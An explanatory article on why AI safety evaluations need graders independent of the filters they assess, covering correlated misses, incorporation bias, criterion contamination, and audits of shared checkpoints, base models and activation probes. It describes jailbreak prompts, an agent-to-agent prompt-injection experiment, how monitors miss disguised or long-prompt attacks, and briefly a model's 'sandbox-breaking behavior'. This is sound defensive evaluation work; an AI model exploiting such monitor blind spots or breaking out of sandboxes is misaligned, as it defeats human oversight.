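# Independence of safety evaluations from the systems and filters they assess

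## What a safety evaluation, a filter and a grader each do

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system produces harmful outputs or could help someone do harm. Evaluators send the system a series of questions or scenarios and study its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026) explains that some evaluators test what the system can do, in hacking or biology for instance, while others look for bad behaviour or examine the developer's safety procedures. The evaluations relevant here report how many harmful outputs the system produced from a given number of prompts.

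Most safety evaluations test large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Ordinary tests of these models measure accuracy, fluency and reasoning. According to *The Scales of Justitia*, a survey of the field by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), safety evaluations also test whether a model's text is toxic, biased or misleading, and whether the model stays safe when someone tries to manipulate it. Safety is harder to score because it takes judgement. A program can score a translation by comparing it with a reference translation, but a person or a model has to judge whether a paragraph about chemistry is dangerous.

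In a safety evaluation, the grader that classifies a system's outputs as harmful or safe is usually another AI model. The product often contains a similar model, a filter that the developer added to block harmful outputs. If the grader resembles the filter, both may miss the same harmful text, and the system can pass the evaluation despite producing it.

### One request through a deployed system

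A filter here means any deployed component that blocks or flags harmful inputs or outputs. The bare model is the main model without such components. When a user types a question into a chatbot, an input filter may check it before it reaches the main model. If the filter blocks the question, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the main model starts writing an answer, and an output filter checks it, often while the model is still writing. The user sees only what the output filter doesn't block.

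*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier design used one filter for the prompt and another for the answer alone. But an answer in code words can look innocent without the prompt, so the newer design checks each stretch of the answer together with the prompt. To save computing, a lightweight filter screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones (about a tenth of the traffic, in one version) to a more accurate filter. In the final version, the first filter is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activations, which adds almost no computation. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic when Anthropic ran it in the background.

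Operators don't have to block everything a filter flags. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open-weight filter model that gives a policy category and a confidence level with each verdict. An operator can use these to automatically block content flagged as cyber abuse with high confidence, and to send content flagged as regulated advice with low confidence to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

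### How a classifier decides

These filters are classifiers, programs that sort texts into classes, here "safe" and "unsafe". Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is a well-documented example. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta further trained a small Llama 2 language model on prompts and responses that its own testers had labelled. The model takes in a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's side or the assistant's. It then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, lists the categories it violates. Like any language model, it computes a probability for each possible next word, and the probability that the first word is "unsafe" serves as the score.

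A score is not yet a decision. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the classifier flags every text that scores above it. Two things can go wrong. A miss is a harmful text that the classifier labels safe, and a false alarm is a harmless text that it labels unsafe. The corresponding rates have different denominators, which people mix up surprisingly often:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{harmful texts labelled safe}}{\text{all harmful texts}}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{harmless texts labelled unsafe}}{\text{all harmless texts}}$$

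Many papers report recall instead, which is one minus the miss rate.

Lowering the threshold for labeling a response unsafe reduces misses but increases false alarms. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran seven safety classifiers on about 35,000 responses to Chinese prompts whose harmful intent the team had disguised in 21 ways. One of the classifiers, Qwen3Guard, has a middle label for doubtful cases. Counting these cases as safe gave a miss rate of 54.6% and a false-alarm rate of 6.8%. Counting them as unsafe lowered the miss rate to 39.8% and raised the false-alarm rate to 14.9%. On the same material, Llama Guard 4 missed 56.9% of the harmful responses, and WildGuard, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, missed 76.9%. These were hard cases, so the rates probably don't carry over to plain English requests, but they show how unreliable a "safe" label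 can be on unfamiliar material.

In practice, developers may set a filter's threshold according to its false alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues tuned one set of filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This is sensible for a product people have to use, but the threshold then also determines the miss rate, and measuring that requires harmful texts with reliable labels.

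### One test prompt through an evaluation

A safety evaluation sends each prompt in a prompt set to the system under test, which may be the bare model or the model with its filters. A grader, which can be a model, a program or a person, then labels each response as harmful or safe. The evaluator counts the labels and reports a rate.

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an early trial benchmark from an industry consortium. It used 43,090 prompts to test 13 chat models, which produced 560,170 responses. Llama Guard was the only grader, and it labelled 27,045 responses (4.8%) unsafe. MLCommons converted each model's percentage of unsafe responses for each type of hazard into a grade, then used the worst of these as the model's overall grade. For simplicity, it left filters and safety instructions out of the systems under test, so the grades describe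 the models alone.

Other evaluations include the filter in the system under test. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) sent 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts, worded to get around a model's safety training, to a chat model called Tulu-2. Alone, the model complied with 79.8% of them. With WildGuard filtering both prompts and responses, the figure fell to 2.4%. OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled each response as compliance or refusal. GPT-4 had also labelled part of WildGuard's training data, so the grader had helped shape the filter it was assessing. I think the drop is far too large for this overlap alone to explain, but the overlap could have affected the 2.4% figure.

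Both percentages are based on labels. An evaluator would like to count ground truth, the label that each output should have under the stated policy, but can only approximate it through careful human labelling or observed outcomes. Careful labellers also disagree. Three annotators labelled a sample of 1,320 responses for MLCommons and were unanimous on 85.4%. In Rao and colleagues' study, agreement on whether a response was harmful reached only 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yang and colleagues had several AI models propose the labels and experts inspect a share of them, checking more where the models disagreed.

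A safety label depends on the policy as much as on the labeller. One test prompt used by Yang and colleagues asks for a translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers as scaremongering. The chatbot translated it faithfully. Under their policy that response is unsafe, because it reproduces the harmful message without correction. One classifier also labelled it unsafe, and another labelled it safe. The second label counts as a miss under this policy, though many people would agree with it.

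MLCommons also used the human sample to check its grader, Llama Guard. Of 660 responses that Llama Guard had flagged, the annotators found 302 harmless. Of 660 that it had passed, they found 88 unsafe. MLCommons weighted these results by the share of flagged and unflagged responses in the full set and calculated an accuracy of 85.6%. The same weighting implies that Llama Guard passed roughly 71,000 unsafe responses and caught fewer than 15,000. Neither number is a proper estimate, because MLCommons drew the sample to cover many models and hazards, not to mirror the full set. But a grader can have both high accuracy and a high miss rate when most outputs are harmless. MLCommons warned against using this trial version to assess the safety of any real system.

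### Why the grader is usually a model

Having three people read each of those 560,170 responses would have required nearly 1.7 million readings, and the annotators found even the small sample time-consuming. Cost and scale are the obvious reasons to use a model instead. Consistency is another, because the same grader with the same instructions can mark later versions of a system in much the same way. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), a paper on safety training, gives these reasons for choosing GPT-4o as its grader, along with the small annotation budgets of universities. It also cites earlier work in which such graders agreed with humans about 80% of the time.

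A high agreement rate can hide a grader's failure to catch harmful outputs. If 5 outputs in 100 are harmful, a grader that labels everything safe agrees with the humans on 95 of them but has a miss rate of 100%. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a more informative check. A human labelled 185 responses from a sample with extra unsafe cases, without seeing the grader's labels, and agreement on unsafe compliance was 0.86 after correction for chance. The researchers also had GPT-4o, from a different vendor than their main grader, rescore 250 responses. GPT-4o was also one of the five models under test, so the roles of grader and tested system overlapped.

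### Guard models do both jobs

A model grader can be a general-purpose model with written instructions or a guard model, which is a classifier trained specifically to recognise unsafe text. Llama Guard and WildGuard are guard models. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, compares three general models and three guard models on the same labelling task. For the study, researchers also trained Llama Guard 3 further on 16,846 examples.

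Guard models serve as both filters and graders because both jobs consist of reading a text, applying a policy and giving a verdict. Inan and colleagues presented Llama Guard as a safeguard for products, and MLCommons picked it as a grader a few months later because its weights were open and its design could be examined. Rao and colleagues offered WildGuard for both moderation and evaluation from the start. A good guard model that anyone can download appeals to product teams and evaluators alike, and neither has much reason to ask what the other chose.

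Using the same model as both filter and grader is a problem because every output that reaches the grader has already passed that model once. With the same threshold and the same input, the grader will repeat the filter's verdict.

### Three meanings of "independent"

People call an evaluation independent for different reasons. Technical independence means that the grader and the filter fail on different cases. Two models with different names can still share a base model, training data or policy text, which can lead both to systematically label the same kind of harmful output safe. MLCommons took a precaution of this sort in 2024, when it graded systems against reference models and excluded any model used to make Llama Guard from serving as a reference.

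A deployed system is an exact combination of model version, filters, thresholds, tools and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). Safety results from testing a different combination may not hold for the deployed system. MLCommons therefore forbade publishers to change the system prompt, weights or safety features of a system whose results they advertise.

Organisational independence concerns the evaluator's money, management and right to publish. It also covers access, because a developer that controls access can limit what an evaluator finds. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release, but got four. According to the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

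An evaluation can be independent of the developer, test the product as deployed, or use a grader independent of the product's filter, without doing the other two. Suppose a university group with no industry money tests a product exactly as users meet it, but grades the outputs with Llama Guard, which the product also uses as its output filter. Its grader would then be useless for finding what the filter missed.

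*Constitutional Classifiers++* came entirely from Anthropic staff, so it had no organisational independence. It tested the model with its filters in place, against people who earned bounties for breaking through, and language models marked the answers against a detailed rubric for each question instead of giving a plain safe-or-unsafe verdict. Yang and colleagues were in nearly the opposite position. They tested four models from other developers and had experts audit the labels, but switched off external filters where they could. Their unsafe rates of 11% to 28% describe the models without those filters, and a product built on one of them might do considerably better.

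A finding that 0% of a system's outputs were harmful can have several explanations. The model may have refused every dangerous request, the filter may have caught whatever harmful outputs the model produced, the prompts may have been too easy, or the grader may have labelled harmful outputs safe. MLCommons has conceded that a good result on its own benchmark means only that the test found no weakness. Anyone who has to release the product, buy it or vouch for it must work out which of these happened, starting with what was tested, what graded the outputs, and who could have published a worse number.

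## How a shared blind spot hides harmful outputs

When evaluators test a system with its filter switched on, the grader has to find the harmful responses that the filter let through. Its conditional miss rate, the share of those responses that it also labels safe, therefore matters more than how often it misses harmful text in general.

Suppose the main model produces $N$ responses, of which $H$ are harmful. The filter misses a fraction $m_F$ of the harmful ones, so $H m_F$ of them reach users, and the true rate of harm after filtering is $H m_F / N$. The grader labels a fraction $c$ of these outputs safe, where $c$ is the conditional miss rate, and flags the rest. If the grader never flags a safe response by mistake, then

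$$\text{measured harm after filtering} = \text{true harm after filtering} \times (1 - c)$$

If the conditional miss rate $c$ is 20%, the evaluation detects four fifths of the harmful outputs that got past the filter. If the grader is the same classifier as the filter and so produces the same classifications, $c$ is 1 and the measured rate is zero, however many harmful outputs got through.

When the grader and the filter use the same classifier, giving the grader a lower threshold catches some of the harmful outputs that the filter missed, because the grader then flags outputs that score between the two thresholds. Harmful outputs that the classifier scores as clearly safe still go undetected, and these may make up most of a blind spot.

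### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 responses are harmful and a filter misses 10% of the harmful ones. It blocks 900 and lets 100 through, so the true rate of harm after filtering is 0.1%. The grader also misses 10% of harmful responses overall, but the number it finds among those 100 depends on how much its misses overlap with the filter's.

If the misses are independent, the grader misses 10% of the 100, as it would of any other harmful responses, and finds 90. If grader and filter are identical, it finds none. Many real pairs probably lie somewhere between, since classifiers with similar training can stumble on the same texts. A correlation coefficient, $\rho$, expresses the overlap. It is 0 for independent misses and, when both classifiers have the same miss rate, 1 for identical ones. If the grader's overall miss rate is $m_G$, the share of harmful responses that both miss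 is

$$m_F m_G + \rho\sqrt{m_F(1-m_F)\,m_G(1-m_G)}$$

If the filter and the grader each miss 10% of harmful responses, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both miss a given harmful response is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Of the 1,000 harmful responses, 100 get past the filter. The grader misses 55 of those 100, a conditional miss rate of 55%, and finds the other 45.

| Overlap between the grader's misses and the filter's | Caught by the grader, of all 1,000 harmful responses | Caught by the grader, of the 100 that got past the filter | Measured rate (true rate 0.1%) |
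|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 900 | 90 | 0.09% |
| Correlation 0.5 | 900 | 45 | 0.045% |
| Identical | 900 | 0 | 0% |

Each of the three graders catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful responses. An evaluator who validates them on ordinary harmful text, without accounting for the filter, will measure a 10% miss rate for each. When the grader is identical to the filter, the 900 responses it catches are the same 900 that the filter had already blocked.

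The evaluator can't correct the result by allowing for that 10%. Dividing 45 by 0.9 gives 50, which is only half of the true figure. The same problem arises in medical testing. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes simulations in which a medical test and the reference used to judge it tended to err on the same patients. All the correction methods compared performed poorly, as one would expect of methods that don't allow for shared errors.

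With a better filter, a smaller correlation is enough to hide most of the harmful responses that get through. Suppose the filter misses only 10 of 1,000 harmful responses (1%), while the grader still misses 100 (10%). A correlation of 0.15 now gives a conditional miss rate of about 55%, and at 0.30 the grader misses nearly all of the 10 that got through. The grader's 100 misses can easily include all 10 of the filter's, and the correlation still looks modest because the grader has 90 other misses. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that the grader will catch what the filter misses, and the conditional miss rate is the better number to ask for.

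A missing verdict can hide a harmful output just as a wrong one can. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of stacked defences against jailbreaks, the main grader was a model that refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses. The tested model had not refused the request in any of these 240 cases, and its answers were substantive and about as long as the ones the grader did score. Counting each of the grader's refusals as a failed attack, as an evaluation script does if it treats every verdict except "unsafe" as safe, would have understated the attacks' success by 7 to 9 percentage points per defence.

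### False alarms can fill the gap

The formula so far leaves out safe responses that the grader flags by mistake. With these included,

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{true rate} \times (1-c) + \text{share of safe responses} \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

where the false-alarm rate counts only alarms on responses that the filter passed. The example has 99,000 safe responses. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds excellent, but it produces 99 false alarms. With a correlation of 0.5 between the misses, the grader therefore raises 45 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, 144 in all, and the evaluation reports 0.144%.

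Fewer than a third of the grader's flags are correct, and it has missed more than half of the harmful outputs. Its estimate still looks like a slightly cautious one from a working grader, because it is close to the true rate of 0.1%. A grader that shared all of the filter's misses but made its own false alarms would report 0.099%, which is even closer to the true rate, though none of its flags would be correct.

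Reading the 144 flagged responses would reveal the 99 false alarms. Removing them leaves 45, which is further from the true count of 100 than the original 144 was. The other 55 harmful outputs are among the nearly 99,000 responses that the grader labelled safe, and only carefully labelling a sample of those could reveal them.

### Over-blocking disappears in the same way

Filters also block harmless material. An evaluator can measure this over-blocking by having the grader label the blocked responses and counting each "safe" label as a wrongful block. Suppose the filter has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it blocks 99 of the 99,000 safe responses. If the grader is the same classifier, it labels all 99 harmful, and the evaluator finds no over-blocking. A filter graded by a copy of itself therefore appears to have no misses and no false alarms.

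Partial overlap again gives a plausible number, but only because the grader's two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the grader has the same false-alarm rate as the filter and their false alarms correlate at 0.5, it recognises about 49 of the 99 wrongful blocks. It also mislabels as safe 45 of the 900 harmful responses that the filter was right to block. The evaluator therefore counts about 94 wrongful blocks, which is close to the true 99, but nearly half of those 94 are harmful responses.

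### The same problem in medical tests

Medical researchers have dealt with this kind of error for decades. They evaluate a new test by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available way to determine who has the disease. In a safety evaluation, the filter corresponds to the new test and the grader to the reference standard.

*The development of QUADAS* (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2003) presents a checklist of 14 questions for judging studies of medical tests. One is whether the reference standard was independent of the test. If the test's own result helps establish the final diagnosis, incorporation bias may occur. The test and the diagnosis will probably agree more often, and the study will overestimate the test's accuracy. The paper's example is a study of MRI scans for diagnosing multiple sclerosis in which the reference standard combines clinical follow-up, spinal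 fluid analysis and the MRI scan itself.

A test under evaluation can also be the entire reference it is judged against, which is an extreme form of incorporation bias. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* criticises three studies of police methods for recognising drug impairment, all of which used a sobriety test both as the test under evaluation and as the reference for whether someone was impaired. This is equivalent to using one classifier as both filter and grader. Human judgement can introduce the bias less visibly. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, it often arises when a clinician's decision serves as the reference, because the clinician often used the test to reach that decision. A human grader who treats the filter's verdict as evidence introduces much the same bias.

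Hiding the test result from the person who sets the reference keeps the result from influencing the reference, but the test and that person can still make the same mistakes. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference was an expert's reading of the same image the AI system had received, and in one more the source of the labels was unclear. The reviewers found no case in which the system's output had influenced the expert. However, when an image doesn't show a lesion, the system and the expert both miss it, and in one study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of the disease that tissue samples confirmed. Alkhattab and Bokhary conclude that addressing this problem requires a reference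 drawn from information the system didn't use.

As an illustration, Alkhattab and Bokhary also compare two evaluations of one family of commercial products. Sensitivity, the share of diseased teeth the products detected, was 92.3% against two readers of the same X-rays and 47.9% against three-dimensional scans that specialists had read separately. The first evaluation covered 60 teeth and the second 339, from different patients and under different conditions, so the difference in reference standard may explain only part of the gap.

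The size of the effect is easier to see in an invented case, where the truth is known. Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, imagined a new typhoid test that detects 80% of infections. The test is compared with blood culture, which detects 50% and never gives a false positive. If the two tests err independently, the new test appears to detect 80%, which is correct. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, both tests detect 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 48% of infections. Since blood culture detects 50%, the new test appears to detect 48 out of every 50 infections, or 96%. At a correlation of 0.5, the highest that these two detection rates allow, it would appear to detect 100%.

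A shared blind spot also makes the filter in the 100,000-response example look better than it is. Suppose the grader labels every response, including the blocked ones, and makes no false alarms. It finds 900 harmful responses. If the grader and filter miss responses independently, the filter let 90 of these 900 through, and its miss rate is correctly measured as 10%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the filter let 45 of the 900 through, and its miss rate appears to be 5%.

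Errors in the grader don't always make the filter look better than it is. If the grader's misses are independent of the filter's, but it also raises 99 false alarms on responses that the filter passed, the filter seems to have let through 189 of 999 harmful responses, a miss rate of 19% instead of 10%. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a similar statistical result, that independent errors in the reference make a test look less sensitive than it is, while dependent errors can make it look more or less sensitive. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) used simulated data to show that, with a flawed reference, even a classifier no better than a coin toss could get a relatively high score on one popular measure of accuracy.

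When an evaluator only wants to know which of two filters is better, the grader's errors often nearly cancel out. Simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* showed strong bias in the difference between two tests only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not. A company creates this situation when it compares its own filter with a competitor's and uses a grader from its own model family. If both filters let 100 harmful outputs through, a grader whose misses correlate at 0.5 with those of the company's filter and not at all with those of the competitor's will find 45 for the company's filter and 90 for the competitor's, which makes the company's filter appear twice as good.

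### Criterion contamination

The grader can share the filter's blind spot even if it isn't a classifier but a simple rule or a set of labels stored years ago, as long as the labels depend on the same features of the text as the filter. Judging a detector against such labels is called criterion contamination, a term from psychological testing.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) cites a study in which some language models predicted depression from a diagnostic interview and others from an interview about the person's life. The models with the diagnostic interview had an advantage, but that interview also determined the depression score they were predicting. The advantage didn't carry over to a separate questionnaire that the patients filled in themselves.

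Xiao applies the idea to filters whose score rises with some surface feature of a text, such as the number of words it shares with a known attack. An evaluation of such a filter is contaminated if its label correlates positively with that feature and sometimes differs from the behaviour that matters. By this definition, a contaminated result can't be taken at face value, but it isn't necessarily inflated.

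Xiao expresses how wrong the result can be in terms of AUC, a common measure of how well a detector ranks texts. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, random scores give 0.5, and ranking every harmless text above every harmful one gives 0.

The proof constructs a case in which a detector ranks texts perfectly by a proxy label but arbitrarily badly by the real behaviour the label stands in for. Each text has two independent random numbers, $S$ and $U$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The detector's score is $S$, and the proxy label marks a text as harmful whenever $S$ is above one half. Every text labelled harmful scores higher than every text labelled safe, so the AUC is 1.

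Now choose any number $a$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If a text's $U$ is at most $a$, its real behaviour matches the proxy label, and otherwise it is the opposite. A text that is really harmful has a score in the upper half with probability $a$, and a text that is really harmless has one there with probability $1-a$. Draw one of each. With probability $a^2$, the harmful text is in the upper half and the harmless one in the lower, and the harmful text scores higher. With probability $2a(1-a)$, both are in the same half, and the harmful text scores higher half of the time. In the remaining cases it scores lower. Therefore

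$$\text{AUC against real behaviour} = a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2a(1-a) = a$$

If $a$ is 0.6, the detector is barely better than chance, and if $a$ is 0, it ranks everything backwards. The evaluation against the proxy label is the same in every case, with the same texts, scores, labels and perfect result. (For an AUC of exactly 1, Xiao uses a slightly different construction, so that label and behaviour still disagree on some texts.)

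The construction is artificial, and few people would knowingly choose a label that is wrong half the time. But a high AUC against the proxy can't show how often the label is wrong. For that, an evaluator needs further information about how the label relates to the behaviour, and Xiao gives one condition that would be enough. Compare the scores of the really harmful texts with the scores of the texts labelled harmful, and suppose that the two distributions never differ by more than $\varepsilon_+$ in the probability they give to any set of scores. Let $\varepsilon_-$ be the same limit for the harmless texts. Then

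$$|\text{AUC against behaviour} - \text{AUC against label}| \le \varepsilon_+ + \varepsilon_-$$

For instance, with limits of 0.05 and 0.03, an AUC of 0.998 against the label would guarantee an AUC of at least 0.918 against the behaviour. But checking the condition directly requires labels of the real behaviour, and an evaluator with enough of them can calculate the AUC against the behaviour without using the condition.

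### The DonkeyRail figures

Xiao also tested a real detector, DonkeyRail, a public classifier meant to catch malicious instructions that spread between AI agents, for example through emails. It measures how much of an agent's reply overlaps with the documents the agent has read. The labels on the 2,995 examples in its stored test set exactly match the presence of one fixed phrase from the original attack. A reply that repeats the phrase also overlaps with its source, so the labels and the detector's scores both depend on copying. DonkeyRail's AUC against these labels was 0.998.

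To get a label that didn't depend on wording, Xiao placed a harmless instruction to do a small sum in one agent's email records and passed each agent's output on to the next. An output counted as positive only if the next two agents both did the sum with new numbers, so copying an old answer wasn't enough. In the primary experiment, the first agent's output was positive in 19 of 72 chains with the model gpt-6-luna. DonkeyRail's AUC on these labels was 0.716, and at its default threshold it missed 8 of the 19 positive outputs.

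Xiao warns against attributing the drop from 0.998 to 0.716 to contamination, because the two figures come from different populations. Nobody recorded what later agents did with the 2,995 older examples, and none of the new outputs contained the phrase, so the new outputs have no AUC against the phrase label. New models, tasks and attacks could account for some or all of the difference. The behavioural figure of 0.716 is also based on 19 positive outputs from variations on a single instruction, and an earlier run with 13 positives gave 0.790. To isolate the effect of the label, someone would have to label the same outputs both by phrase and by behaviour.

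The missing phrase is itself informative. Across both runs, 32 outputs passed the instruction on effectively. A grader using the old criterion would have labelled all 32 safe and reported a rate of zero, with or without a filter.

Some of the detector's published error rates were also unreliable because the public code estimated them by interpolating between points on a curve instead of counting decisions at the chosen threshold. This affected all 21 published configurations. For one of them, the code gave a false-alarm rate of 50%, while direct counting gave 1.5%. The formulas for measured harm require rates counted at the threshold the deployed filter uses.

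Xiao checked for over-blocking with another measure that didn't depend on the detector, which was whether the agent had completed a legitimate task. Some of these tasks explicitly required the agent to quote a harmless message or reuse it as a template. Two models completed 123 of these tasks with the full text in place, and DonkeyRail flagged every reply. A grader that also measured overlap would have flagged them all too.

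## Listing what an evaluation shares with the system it tests

The overlap between a grader's misses and a filter's depends on what the two have in common, which an auditor can often find out before running any tests. The auditor first writes two lists. The product's list contains the main model, every filter and its threshold, and each filter's base model, training data and policy. The evaluation's list contains the prompts, the grader and its instructions, the grader's base model and training data, the source of any human labels, and the code that runs the test and counts the results. The auditor then compares the lists line by line.

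An evaluator can easily leave something off the product's list. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products with the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. Both older models belong on Fable's list, because users read their answers. If an evaluator chose Opus 5 as the grader, Opus 5 would be grading some of its own answers.

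The lists also need to state exact versions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog review of Anthropic's documentation, thezvi points out that the outside evaluator METR tested an early version of the model that was stronger at AI research than the released one.

An auditor can use matches between the lists to decide which pairs of grader and filter to test first. A match doesn't prove that the grader and the filter miss the same outputs, and how often they do varies from pair to pair. The match is closest when the grader and the filter are the same model.

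### The same checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a filter and a grader load the same checkpoint and apply the same threshold to the same inputs, they will miss exactly the same cases.

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes tools for filtering and for evaluation, and its documentation shows how easily the two can share a component. *Safety Harness Evaluations* describes a test program with two benchmarks. Each uses a guard model as judge and reports a "safety rate", the fraction of outputs that the judge labelled safe. One benchmark accepts only NVIDIA's own guard model and the other accepts only WildGuard, and any other judge causes an error.

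NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* gives an example of a filtered product, and its content-safety filter is the same NVIDIA guard model. The model's own page, NVIDIA's *llama 3 1 nemoguard 8b content safety*, supplies the base model and the policy. A customer who followed both sets of instructions would end up with these lists:

| Component | Product | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Whichever model or product the customer connects |
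| Filter or grader | NemoGuard 8B Content Safety | NemoGuard 8B Content Safety |
| Its base model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Its policy | NVIDIA's risk taxonomy | NVIDIA's risk taxonomy |
| Prompts | Whatever users type | NVIDIA's content safety dataset |

If the customer connects the filtered product and the filter checks its outputs, the safety rate will be close to 100% whatever the responses contain. Connecting the bare model instead gives a usable estimate of how that model behaves, subject to the judge's ordinary errors. But the estimate can't show what the filter will miss, because the judge also labels those responses safe.

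An auditor can't rely on names to find this overlap. The harness's settings list the guard model under the prefix "meta", while the guardrails example lists it under "nvidia". The auditor can check whether two models are the same by comparing hashes of their weight files (short codes that change if any part of a file changes). If a vendor hosts the filter and keeps the weights private, the auditor can send a few hundred borderline texts to both models and compare the scores, since two different models often give the same labels but hardly ever the same scores to several decimal places.

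### The same base model with different fine-tuning

Developers usually make a guard model by fine-tuning (further training) a general language model, as Meta did for Llama Guard. Two guard models can therefore come from the same general model even if their names, training sets and weights differ.

NVIDIA's tools also contain this case. The built-in content-safety filter in NVIDIA's *Default Guardrail Configurations* checks user inputs and model outputs with a newer guard model, version 3. According to NVIDIA, version 3 covers nine languages and was trained on a new synthetic dataset, but it is again based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A customer who adopts this filter but keeps the old harness will be using version 2 to grade what version 3 let through.

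NVIDIA fine-tuned both versions with LoRA, a method that keeps the base model's weights fixed and trains a small number of new ones. Both versions therefore start with the same gaps. If the base model never learned the slang drug dealers use in some city, neither version will recognise it unless the fine-tuning examples taught it. Version 3's extra training may have closed some of these gaps, so the two versions may share fewer of them than if both were built on a single checkpoint.

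A model's documentation normally names its base model. If it doesn't, the tokenizer can help identify the base, because models with a common base usually share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The NVIDIA harness requires the Llama tokenizer for NVIDIA's guard model and the Mistral tokenizer for WildGuard, which has a Mistral base. WildGuard is therefore the less closely related judge for a product that uses NVIDIA's filter, though WildGuard and the filter could still share training labels or assumptions about harm.

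### Probes that read the tested model's internal states

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text. In the simplest design, it multiplies the activations $x_t$ at token $t$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability of harm with the function $\sigma$:

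$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top x_t + b)$$

A probe is cheap because the main model computes its activations anyway, but it makes the filter depend on the model it guards.

Cunningham and colleagues feed their probe the activations from every layer, because probes with fewer layers let more attacks through. During training they average its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger a block. In the version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, where higher means more likely harmful:

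$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives −2 and the classifier gives +2, the result is −0.2, so the classifier can't outweigh an equally confident probe. The classifier has no effect on exchanges that the probe doesn't pass on. An auditor who lists only the Haiku classifier as the filter would miss the component that decides most cases.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the probes that Google now runs in products with its Gemini models. The paper's probes read activations from a single middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts, not in the model's answers. A combined design uses the probe's classification alone when its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and otherwise sends the prompt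 to a Gemini model with written instructions. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

Which attacks a probe misses depends partly on how it combines the scores of many tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because a short harmful passage hardly changes the average. The probe they selected uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed 3%. This difference would not have appeared in an evaluation with only short prompts, however good its grader was.

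The filter also depends on the exact weights of the main model. Updating the model changes its activations, so the developer has to retrain or at least retest the probe. For example, Cunningham and colleagues ran their detailed comparisons of probes on Claude Sonnet 4, so those figures don't measure the performance of the probe that reads Sonnet 4.5's activations.

Less obviously, a probe and a grader can both depend on what the main model recognises. If nothing in the model's activations distinguishes a disguised request from a harmless one, the probe has nothing to detect, and a grader made from the same model may well fail on the same request. In Google's design, this concern also applies within the filter, because Gemini 2.5 Flash can be both the model whose activations the probe reads and the model that decides the doubtful cases. The selected probe and Flash each missed 8.58% of short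 attack prompts, but equal rates don't show whether they missed the same prompts. On prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to disguise the attack, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%, so Flash caught at least half of the attacks that the probe missed.

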